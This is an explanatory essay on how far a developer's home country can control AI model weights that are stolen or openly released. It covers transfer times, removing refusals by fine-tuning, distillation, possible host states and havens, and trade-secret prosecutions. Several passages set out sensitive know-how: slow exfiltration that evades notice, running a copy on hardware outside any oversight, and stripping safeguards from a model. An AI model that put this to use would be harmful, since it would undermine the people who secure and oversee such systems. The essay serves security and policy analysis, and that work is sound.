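# Jurisdictional limits on controlling stolen or openly released AI model weights

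## What has to cross a border for a model to leave its home country's control?

A trained AI model is a computer file containing the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model gives useful answers. The largest models have trillions of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is called inference. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

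Model weights are files that are easy to copy, but police can generally act only within their own country. The country whose law governs the developer (the home state) can give the developer orders and search its offices. If the weights are stolen or the developer publishes them, a copy may end up on a server in another country (the host state), under that country's police and courts. The home state can seldom seize or delete that copy without the host state's help, so its control depends largely on what crossed the border and who could have noticed.

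### What a copy is worth

RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want a model's weights more than a developer's other assets. The weights are the end product of expensive computing time, training data and research into better methods. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that costs for the most advanced models grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

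Someone who wants an equal model without the file has to pay for all of that again. According to RAND, someone who has the file needs two more things: computing power for inference and the model's architecture. RAND estimated the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. It is a small amount of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens of output. This somewhat overstates what a thief could get, because RAND's price assumes efficient machines that are already running.

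A stolen copy of a model's weights loses commercial value as training methods improve, but the model keeps its abilities, including any dangerous ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights, which a developer can keep in one guarded place, from the know-how behind them, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The weights reveal some of that know-how, but a thief who wants to build the next model needs much more of it. The paper also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competent developer could train the equal of a two-year-old stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power. The claim that the file is worth most of the training cost is therefore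 about right on the day of the theft and less accurate every month afterwards.

### Why the developer's controls stay behind

A developer that hosts its own model can update safety filters, watch for patterns of misuse, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. These controls work because every request passes through the developer's servers. The filters, usage records and account controls depend on separate programs that run alongside the model, and copying the weights does not copy those programs.

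Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard does travel with a model because it is in the weights. But whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training, called fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release of two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past the refusals, and that OpenAI would have no means of adding protections or revoking access. Before release, the company therefore fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse to see how capable it would become.

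Organisations that favour open release accept the same premise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. They hold that once a model's weights are released, its publisher can no longer observe how people use it or trace a particular misuse back to its source. The publisher also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can, because a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

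Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields what AI security most needs. Two items on the resulting list would protect weights with hardware. Confidential computing, which seals weights inside protected hardware while a machine uses them, ranks fourth by importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold weights ranks eighth. Both still need development, and both protect only a copy that is still inside the hardware, so neither would do anything about an unprotected copy already abroad. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, conclude that a leak or theft may significantly undermine the American government's ability to respond, so protection has to be in place before a sufficiently capable model exists.

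### Four ways across

Stealing a closed model's weights means secretly transferring a copy of the whole file. The original stays in place, so nothing is missing afterward. The developer's own security staff have the best chance of noticing the theft, because they may see an employee opening files without a reason or a very large outbound transfer, and RAND considers the size of the leading models an advantage for the defender. Once the copy has left, the staff can no longer see what happens to it. As of 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the copies apparently came from outsiders to whom the developer had given restricted or early access, not from a break-in.

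When a developer openly publishes a model's weights, anyone can notice the release, including the home state's government, but nobody can follow the copies, because each downloader can pass the file on. The terms of release often permit this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), which covers a large Chinese open-weight model, grants its permissions free of charge to anyone who obtains a copy, including the weights. Tse and colleagues describe such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

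A customer abroad who uses a hosted model doesn't receive the weights. Only the customer's questions and the model's answers cross the border. The developer can see both, along with the account used (though not necessarily the real person behind it), and can end the service. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries, who had no copies of the weights, lost access without warning.

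Distillation is a difficult case because it moves some of a model's abilities across the border without moving its weight file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A foreign developer sends the hosted model many prompts, keeps the answers, and trains its own model on them. The new model is made abroad and has different weights, but it gains some of the teacher's abilities. Distillation saves the developer less money than stealing the weights would, because the developer still has to pay for a training run.

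The traffic is also small. A billion tokens of answers come to about 750 million words, or roughly 4.5 gigabytes at six characters a word. Only the teacher model's developer is well placed to notice distillation, and each request may look like one from an ordinary customer. The developer has to judge from the volume and pattern of requests, and its suspicions are hard to prove publicly. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

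### How big the file is and how fast it moves

A model's file size depends on how many weights (also called parameters) it has and how many bits store each one. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which comes to 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary drive. Sending it takes about 19 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, and about three hours at 1 gigabit a second. The table repeats the calculation for 8-bit storage and for a model of 20 billion parameters, the nominal size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All the sizes and times are calculated, and the times assume that the line runs at full speed throughout.

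| Parameters | Bits per weight | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 37 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| 20 billion | 4 | 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 20 billion | 8 | 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 160 seconds |

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes, about a tenth more than the simple sum. Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling number to every block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes (arithmetic). The rest presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. At 1.56 terabytes, the faster line needs 21 minutes instead of 19.

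On these numbers, RAND's point that size helps the defender applies mainly to a thief in a hurry. A patient thief who limits the transfer to 10 megabits a second needs about 13 days to copy the 4-bit file (arithmetic), but a stream that slow is much harder to notice in a company's normal traffic. An insider who walks out with a drive produces no outgoing traffic. For the small model, size is hardly an obstacle to anyone. Running the large model, however, takes a server with many accelerators, the specialised chips on which such models run.

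### Making rules and making arrests

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make rules about conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to arrest, search or seize, which it can normally use only within its own territory.

States claim the power to prescribe, or make binding rules, on several grounds, and territory is the strongest. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, and many states include acts that only begin or end there. On this view, a hacker in another country who copies a file from a server in California has acted partly in California. Nationality is nearly as strong a ground. A state may bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so an American engineer who carries weights abroad remains subject to American law.

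The other two grounds matter more for weights but have weaker legal support. Under the effects doctrine, a state claims authority over conduct wholly abroad that did substantial harm at home. American courts developed the doctrine in competition cases, and other governments have often objected to it. The protective principle covers a narrow class of foreign acts against the state's security or basic functions, and the textbook example is forging its currency. A government could argue that running a stolen model with dangerous cyber abilities belongs in that class, but little precedent supports this argument.

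Several states can validly apply their laws to the same act, but each can generally enforce them only on its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. In practice, this means the state needs the other's consent. The other state may give consent in advance, through a treaty on extradition or help with evidence, or for a single case, but it may also refuse.

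The shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 shows that a country can have the right to prosecute people it cannot arrest. The Netherlands had good grounds to prosecute because 196 of the 298 dead were Dutch and Ukraine had transferred its own claim to the Dutch authorities. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison. Two are Russian citizens, and Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its own citizens. The convictions are valid in Dutch law, but Dutch police have no power to arrest the men abroad.

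If a home state traces stolen weights to a drive in a state that won't cooperate, it may be entitled to criminalize the copying, but it still needs the other state's police to seize the drive. Hosted access usually avoids this problem because the developer and the servers are usually in the home state, which can simply order the developer to act. The home state can also forbid a developer to publish weights openly, but after release the file is in the hands of strangers, many of whom have no territorial or national tie to that state and may have broken no law by downloading it. Distillation gives the home state the weakest basis for control. It can claim authority over what the distiller did on the teacher model's servers, but the student model's weights were never in its territory, so any rule about them would have to rest on the effects or protective principle of jurisdiction.

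## Where could the weights be stored, and where could they be run?

Storing a model's weights takes little more than disk space, and even a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on one drive. Running it at a useful speed takes at least eight of the most advanced accelerators, which few countries have in quantity. A country may therefore shelter weights it cannot use, and a thief may store them in one country and run them in another.

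### Whose law covers the stored file

Most open-weight models reach their users through public repositories, websites where developers upload models for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face, a US-based company. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models. Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its hardware. The sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026).

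Hugging Face is subject to American law with or without the sale to Nvidia. An American court could order it to remove a file from all its servers, including any abroad, because the order binds the company. The sale may still matter, because Nvidia depends on the US government for export licences and would probably find an informal request harder to refuse than an independent Hugging Face would. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia counts possible government restrictions on open models, and on models of Chinese origin, among the risks to the business.

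China has its own repositories. The best known is Alibaba's ModelScope, which the model card for *Kimi K3* links to. Alibaba is subject to Chinese law, so an American order to delete K3 could remove it from Hugging Face while it stayed on ModelScope. Foreign governments could put some pressure on Alibaba because its shares trade in New York and it does business in many countries, but the Chinese authorities could forbid it to comply. If China ordered the deletion instead, Alibaba would have to obey, but K3 could stay on Hugging Face, which could refuse the order.

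Whoever gives the order also has to find every copy. One Hugging Face user has republished an older Moonshot model as aura-v1, along with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*. That copy has a label naming the original, but someone who wanted to hide a copy would leave the label out.

Peer-to-peer sharing needs no central host. Programs such as BitTorrent split a file into pieces, and each person who downloads the pieces also sends them to others. Meta's LLaMA weights spread this way in 2023. Participants are subject to the laws of the countries where they live, so a popular file can involve thousands of people under dozens of legal systems. One complete copy is enough to restart the sharing. A court can act against a website that lists such files, but the weights are stored on the participants' machines.

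Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints and legal notices from abroad. The country where their machines are located can still seize the machines, and the country where their operators live can arrest the operators. Their business depends on police in both places doing nothing. Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware gangs, kept machines in Amsterdam. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on it, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers but had no power to arrest its operators in Russia.

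A private drive is the simplest case legally, because the country where the drive is located has full authority to seize it if its police know it exists and have grounds for a warrant. It is also the hardest case in practice, since an unplugged drive sends no network traffic and police will usually need an informant to learn about it.

### What it takes to run a large model

In its announcement of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends running the model on a "supernode" of 64 or more accelerators, linked fast enough to work almost as one machine. This recommendation is meant for efficiency, which matters to a business with many users. The model can run on much less hardware, and the minimum depends mainly on memory.

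K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its weights in blocks called experts. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, and each token passes through only 16 per layer. A token therefore uses about 103 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main American rival, showed that a single server can hold K3's weights. Its engineers loaded the model onto eight AMD MI355X accelerators, each with about 309 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up 205 gigabytes on each, and AMD estimated that the remaining memory could hold a conversation of a million tokens. The server then completed a standard test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens on each exchange, but AMD made no claims about speed.

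Nvidia has published test speeds and instructions for running *Kimi K3* on 32 of its older H200 accelerators, or on 16 of the newer GB200 or GB300. The tests imitated an AI agent at work, with prompts of typically 64,000 tokens and answers of 400. The 32 H200s handled four requests at once, at about 40 tokens a second each. Sixteen GB300s handled 24 at once, at about 58 tokens a second each. Per accelerator, the GB300s produced nearly 18 times as much output, partly because a small second model guessed the next tokens in advance. An operator with older accelerators can therefore run K3, but for far fewer users.

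Smaller models need much less. Moonshot's earlier K2 has about a trillion weights, and the guide in the aura-v1 copy lists 16 H200s as the smallest set-up for the 8-bit version. For a later K2 model with 4-bit weights, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s, which fit in one server. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b to run in 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer machines without monitoring by a cloud provider.

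| Model | Hardware | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 64 or more accelerators | Recommended for efficiency |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H200s | Published set-up with older accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 16 GB200s or GB300s | Published set-up with newer accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 8 MI355Xs | Tested on one server, speed not stated |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 16 H200s | Smallest recommended set-up |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit | 8 H200s | Smallest recommended set-up |
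| gpt-oss-120b | One 80-gigabyte accelerator | Design target |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 gigabytes of memory | Design target |

Someone without a server full of accelerators could run K3 slowly from ordinary computer memory. AMD's breakdown of the file allows a rough estimate of the speed. Each token needs 16 of every 896 experts, or about 26 of their 1,446 gigabytes, plus roughly 110 gigabytes of other weights that every token uses. A large server can read perhaps 500 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory, so it could produce three or four tokens a second at best. If the experts don't fit in memory and must be read from a drive at 10 gigabytes a second, each token takes almost three seconds, and a 400-token answer takes about 19 minutes.

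Running a model slowly doesn't make its answers worse, because the weights are the same, but compressing the weights can. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the published version should lose little accuracy. Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, has published a guide to compressed versions of K3. At two bits per weight, the file would shrink to about 700 gigabytes (calculated), but each weight could take only four possible values before scaling, and a model compressed that far usually makes more mistakes.

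How much speed matters depends on the use. Someone with a few dangerous questions can wait overnight for the answers, but slow output is a bigger problem for a hacker who wants the model to work its way through a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes in which K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. An attacker with that success rate needs many attempts, and at three tokens a second, a million tokens of output take nearly four days.

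### Three tests of a host state

How useful a country is as a refuge for a copy of the weights depends on whether its government wants to shelter the copy, whether the country has the accelerators and electricity to run it, and how much pressure other countries can apply.

Most of the world's accelerators are in the United States and China. According to 2025 data from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large accelerator clusters and China has about 15 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind the leading models at about 90 percent. Gomes also cites a 2024 count that found accelerators in the public clouds of only 30 countries.

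These shares matter a great deal for training the next leading model or serving millions of people, but much less for running one copy. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers can realistically aim to run models on their own machines, though they can't keep up with the leaders in training them. The same applies to a state that shelters a stolen model. Eight MI355Xs draw about 11 kilowatts, which a modest diesel generator can supply. A single server would also be harder to find than a covert data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track accelerators from the factory onward because covert data centres may be hard to detect.

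China is the safest place to keep a copy of an American developer's model. Its government would have an obvious interest in studying the model, though it would probably not admit to having it. China also makes its own AI accelerators, and it has no extradition treaty with the United States. The United States has already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so it has fewer threats left to make. It could still impose trade measures, but these hurt both sides. However, the protection would depend on the Chinese government, whose police could act against a private holder of the weights if it decided that the holder was a danger to China.

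Russia would be nearly as willing, and after years of sanctions Western governments have little more to threaten it with. Its weakness is hardware, because the United States and its allies have restricted chip sales to Russia since 2022. Those restrictions would limit a large service much more than someone running a single copy of the model. Chervonenkis, a supercomputer that the Russian company Yandex brought into use in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty of them have enough memory to hold K3's weights, and a practical set-up might take 32, or 2 percent of the machine.

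The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in almost the opposite position. They have money and electricity, but their supply of accelerators depends on American licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At 16 accelerators per copy, a full allocation could run more than 2,000 copies of K3. Neither government has much reason to risk that supply for stolen weights, so the Gulf is a poor place to run them as long as the American government knows what is running there.

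The main difficulty in Southeast Asia is detecting a copy of the model. Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor have many data centres, a large share of them built for foreign tenants. A customer in another country can rent accelerators there and load any file onto them, and neither the data centre's owner nor the local government can easily tell which model is running. Both governments depend on foreign trade and imported chips and would probably act on a well-documented complaint, but somebody would first have to notice the copy. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns rentals of this kind. Smuggled accelerators add capacity that is missing from official figures.

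The weights can be stored in a weak state with little computing power for as long as the drive lasts. To run a large model there, someone would have to bring in a server, spare parts and a person who could repair it. Foreign governments can threaten to withhold aid or loans, but the officials who give in may not control the area where the drive is kept. The holder could therefore keep a spare copy there, run another on rented machines elsewhere, and use the spare to replace it if police shut it down.

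### The data haven on Sealand

The hosts considered so far are all states, but some people have looked for a place with no government. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes the best-known attempt, which used a British sea fort from the Second World War. The fort stood off the east coast of England, outside the three-mile limit of British waters. Roy Bates, who had run an unlicensed radio station, took it over and in September 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand.

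In 1968 Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. An English court held that it had no jurisdiction, because Parliament had never extended the relevant law that far. British officials then decided that evicting the family wasn't worth the use of force or a special law. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987 and has claimed jurisdiction over Sealand since then, without forcing a confrontation.

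HavenCo opened on the platform in 2000. Its founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, expected to sell data storage to companies that feared subpoenas, and they projected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. They described server rooms filled with nitrogen, which nobody could enter without scuba gear, but the nitrogen was a myth. The company found about ten customers, mostly online gambling sites. Its fibre-optic link to England came late, and then the company providing service over it went bankrupt. That left HavenCo with a satellite link of 128 kilobits a second. At that speed, K3's weights would take about three years to send (arithmetic).

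HavenCo's trouble came from its hosts, the Bates family, and Britain never raided its servers. In 2002 a Malaysian businessman proposed to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The family refused, fearing that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure them. Later that year they took over the company under an agreement with Lackey. Lackey says they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and seized the personal computers he had left behind. Michael Bates disputes this and says that he also put a great deal into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

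In their business plan, the founders listed breach of contract as the only risk from the Bates family, and considered it unlikely because HavenCo would control the platform. Lackey believed the family did breach the contract, but Sealand had no independent court to hear his complaint. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much, since its customers needed protection from Sealand as well as from foreign governments.

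Sealand wasn't independent in practice either. When fire broke out in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter flew the only man on board to hospital. Anyone who hid weights on such a platform would also depend on a real country for supplies and data links. The platform's hosts could copy the weights for themselves, too.

### Servers on ships and in orbit

A ship has a clearer legal position than Sealand. On the high seas, the state whose flag it flies has jurisdiction over it, and other states generally need that state's consent to board. Exceptions include piracy and ships with no nationality, which any state's warship may board. In territorial waters the coastal state also has authority, though it must let peaceful foreign ships pass through. In port its authority is nearly complete. A ship full of servers needs fuel and repairs, so either it or its supply boats must come into port regularly.

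A foreign flag doesn't guarantee a ship protection from US law. In 1988 an American named Weiner flew a Sealand flag on his radio ship, the Sarah, off Long Island. The US government obtained and served a restraining order within three days of the first broadcast. Grimmelmann recounts that the court treated the Sarah as an American vessel because Weiner had registered it in Maine to get it out of Boston harbour. Honduran registration had not protected him the year before either.

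The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows any state that can receive unauthorised radio or television broadcasts from the high seas to arrest the broadcasters and seize their equipment. But the convention defines these broadcasts as intended for the general public, which would hardly cover a model that answers individual users over a satellite link. The home state would therefore normally need the flag state's permission to board a foreign ship running stolen weights on the high seas.

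A similar rule applies in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each state is responsible for what its companies do in space. Several companies now plan data centres in orbit, partly because some orbits get almost constant sunlight. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

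The American government could order the three American companies to delete a file, and it could search their offices and ground stations in the United States if they refused. A copy on a Chinese satellite would be under Chinese jurisdiction, just like a copy in Shanghai. But police can't seize a machine in orbit, so even the state that registered the satellite would need control of the radio link to delete the file. Current satellite hardware also has too little memory for the largest models. The H100 on Starcloud's satellite has 80 gigabytes, about a twentieth of what K3's weights take up.

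## What can the home country do about stolen weights held abroad?

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory in California copies the weights of its newest closed model, then flies to Shanghai to join a company that wants to run it. By the time the laboratory's security staff find the transfer in their logs, three copies are abroad. One is in an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore, another is with a small hosting firm in Malaysia, and the third is on the Shanghai company's machines. American law covers all of this. An American court could probably deal with the Singapore copy within days but may never be able to do anything about the Shanghai one.

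The example is invented, and no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone has broken into a leading laboratory and taken a closed model's weights. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes several lesser breaches. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository, where OpenAI says it doesn't keep weights. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user records. An undetected theft would leave no public record, and a laboratory that detected one might not disclose it.

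### Charging the thief

The main American law against such a theft is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It protects trade secrets, which are valuable because others don't have them and which their owners take reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit that description well. Under the Act, theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. A second crime, economic espionage, carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it.

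American courts presume that a criminal law applies only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise, as it did in section 1837. The text, in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1837*, extends the Act to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Copying the file in California clearly meets the second condition, and a hacker who copied it from abroad would probably meet it too.

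A later buyer of the file is harder to prosecute. Knowingly receiving a stolen trade secret is also a crime under the Act, but if the buyer had no part in the theft, prosecutors would have to argue that someone else's copying in California furthered the buyer's offence. If a foreigner copied the weights from a data centre outside the United States, there might be no act in the United States for prosecutors to rely on.

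The closest prosecution to a weight-theft case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he allegedly had an intern use his ID card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. Federal agents arrested him in California in March 2024. At that time, the Justice Department did not allege that he had given either company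 specific stolen data, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge considered what Ding knew and intended during the uploads, but Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until late 2023. In that application he offered to help the country build computing power.

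Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison on the theft counts. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

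If the ruling stands, prosecutors bringing the heavier charge over stolen weights will need evidence of what the thief knew about a foreign government when he copied the file. His later dealings with that government may not be enough. The theft charge is easier to prove, but a sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects a senior job in return for a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The prosecution also depended on Ding being in California.

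### Bringing the thief back

The home country can ask another state to extradite a person, which means arresting him and handing him over for trial. Extradition usually requires a treaty and an act that is a crime in both countries, and many states refuse to surrender their own citizens. It applies only to the person, so it does not bring back the file. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. The engineer in the example is therefore safe from an American trial as long as he stays in Shanghai and the Chinese authorities want him there.

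A thief who has been charged risks arrest if he travels. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from an employee of GE Aviation. In April 2018 he went to Belgium to meet the employee, who was by then working with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu, and Belgium extradited him to the United States that October. In 2022 an American judge sentenced him to 20 years for offences that included attempted economic espionage. An open charge can limit where a thief travels for the rest of his life, though he can still do a lot with a model without leaving China.

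Prosecutors would much rather arrest a suspect before he leaves the country. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recording device behind a television in one of the company's conference rooms. He faces one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that the trial should begin in January.

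The charge does not concern model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying either. Prosecutors do allege that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, dated three days after his arrest. They told the court that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. His lawyer replied that his client had an interview for American citizenship in November.

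The judge first held Alfozan as a flight risk, then allowed his release in November on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes a defence motion. In it, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding nothing new to support the theory that he was stealing trade secrets, or the speculation that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

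### Asking the host state to search

The home country can ask the host state for legal assistance. The host state's authorities can then use their own powers to obtain records from a hosting firm, search its premises and seize its machines.

Malaysia has treaties with the United States on both extradition and legal assistance, so its police would probably act against the hosting firm in the example, but the process can be slow. In 2013 an American government review found that the United States itself took about ten months on average to answer requests for legal assistance from abroad. A file the size of Kimi K3's can move to another country in about 20 minutes. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask each other to freeze data quickly while a formal request is on its way, but China and Russia have not joined it. Even a fast seizure removes only the copy on the seized machine,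 though police may find records of where else the file went if the host kept any.

China and the United States signed a legal assistance agreement in 2000, but either side may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. The Chinese government can therefore decline an American request about the machines in Shanghai without breaking the agreement. A 2018 Chinese law also bars companies and individuals from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval.

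### Suing the company that uses the weights

The laboratory could sue both the engineer and the Shanghai company under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without waiting for a prosecutor. It can ask a federal court to forbid use of the weights, order the defendants to destroy their copies and award damages. If the theft was deliberate, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

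*Motorola v. Hytera* is the leading case on how far such a suit can reach. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had struggled to develop a competing product. It hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of documents and files before leaving Motorola, and then sold radios that worked just like Motorola's, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a trade-secret award of $407 million.

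The court decided that section 1837, which Congress had written for criminal cases, also governs civil suits. Maslon's *Court Ruling Extends Reach of the DTSA* explains that Motorola therefore needed to show only one act in the United States that furthered the misappropriation. Because Hytera had marketed its radios at American trade shows, Motorola could recover damages based on the resulting sales worldwide. IP Update's *Message Received* (2024) reports that the court ordered a cut in the copyright damages to exclude foreign sales. A laboratory would probably rely on trade-secret law anyway, because it is doubtful that copyright protects weights, which a training process produces without a human author.

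Two scholars criticized the ruling in *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024). They were surprised at how easily the court extended a criminal provision to civil suits, and they think the result conflicts with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. Courts elsewhere in the United States could still decide differently. The objection matters less for stolen weights, at least when the thief copied them from a machine in California, because the theft itself then took place in the United States.

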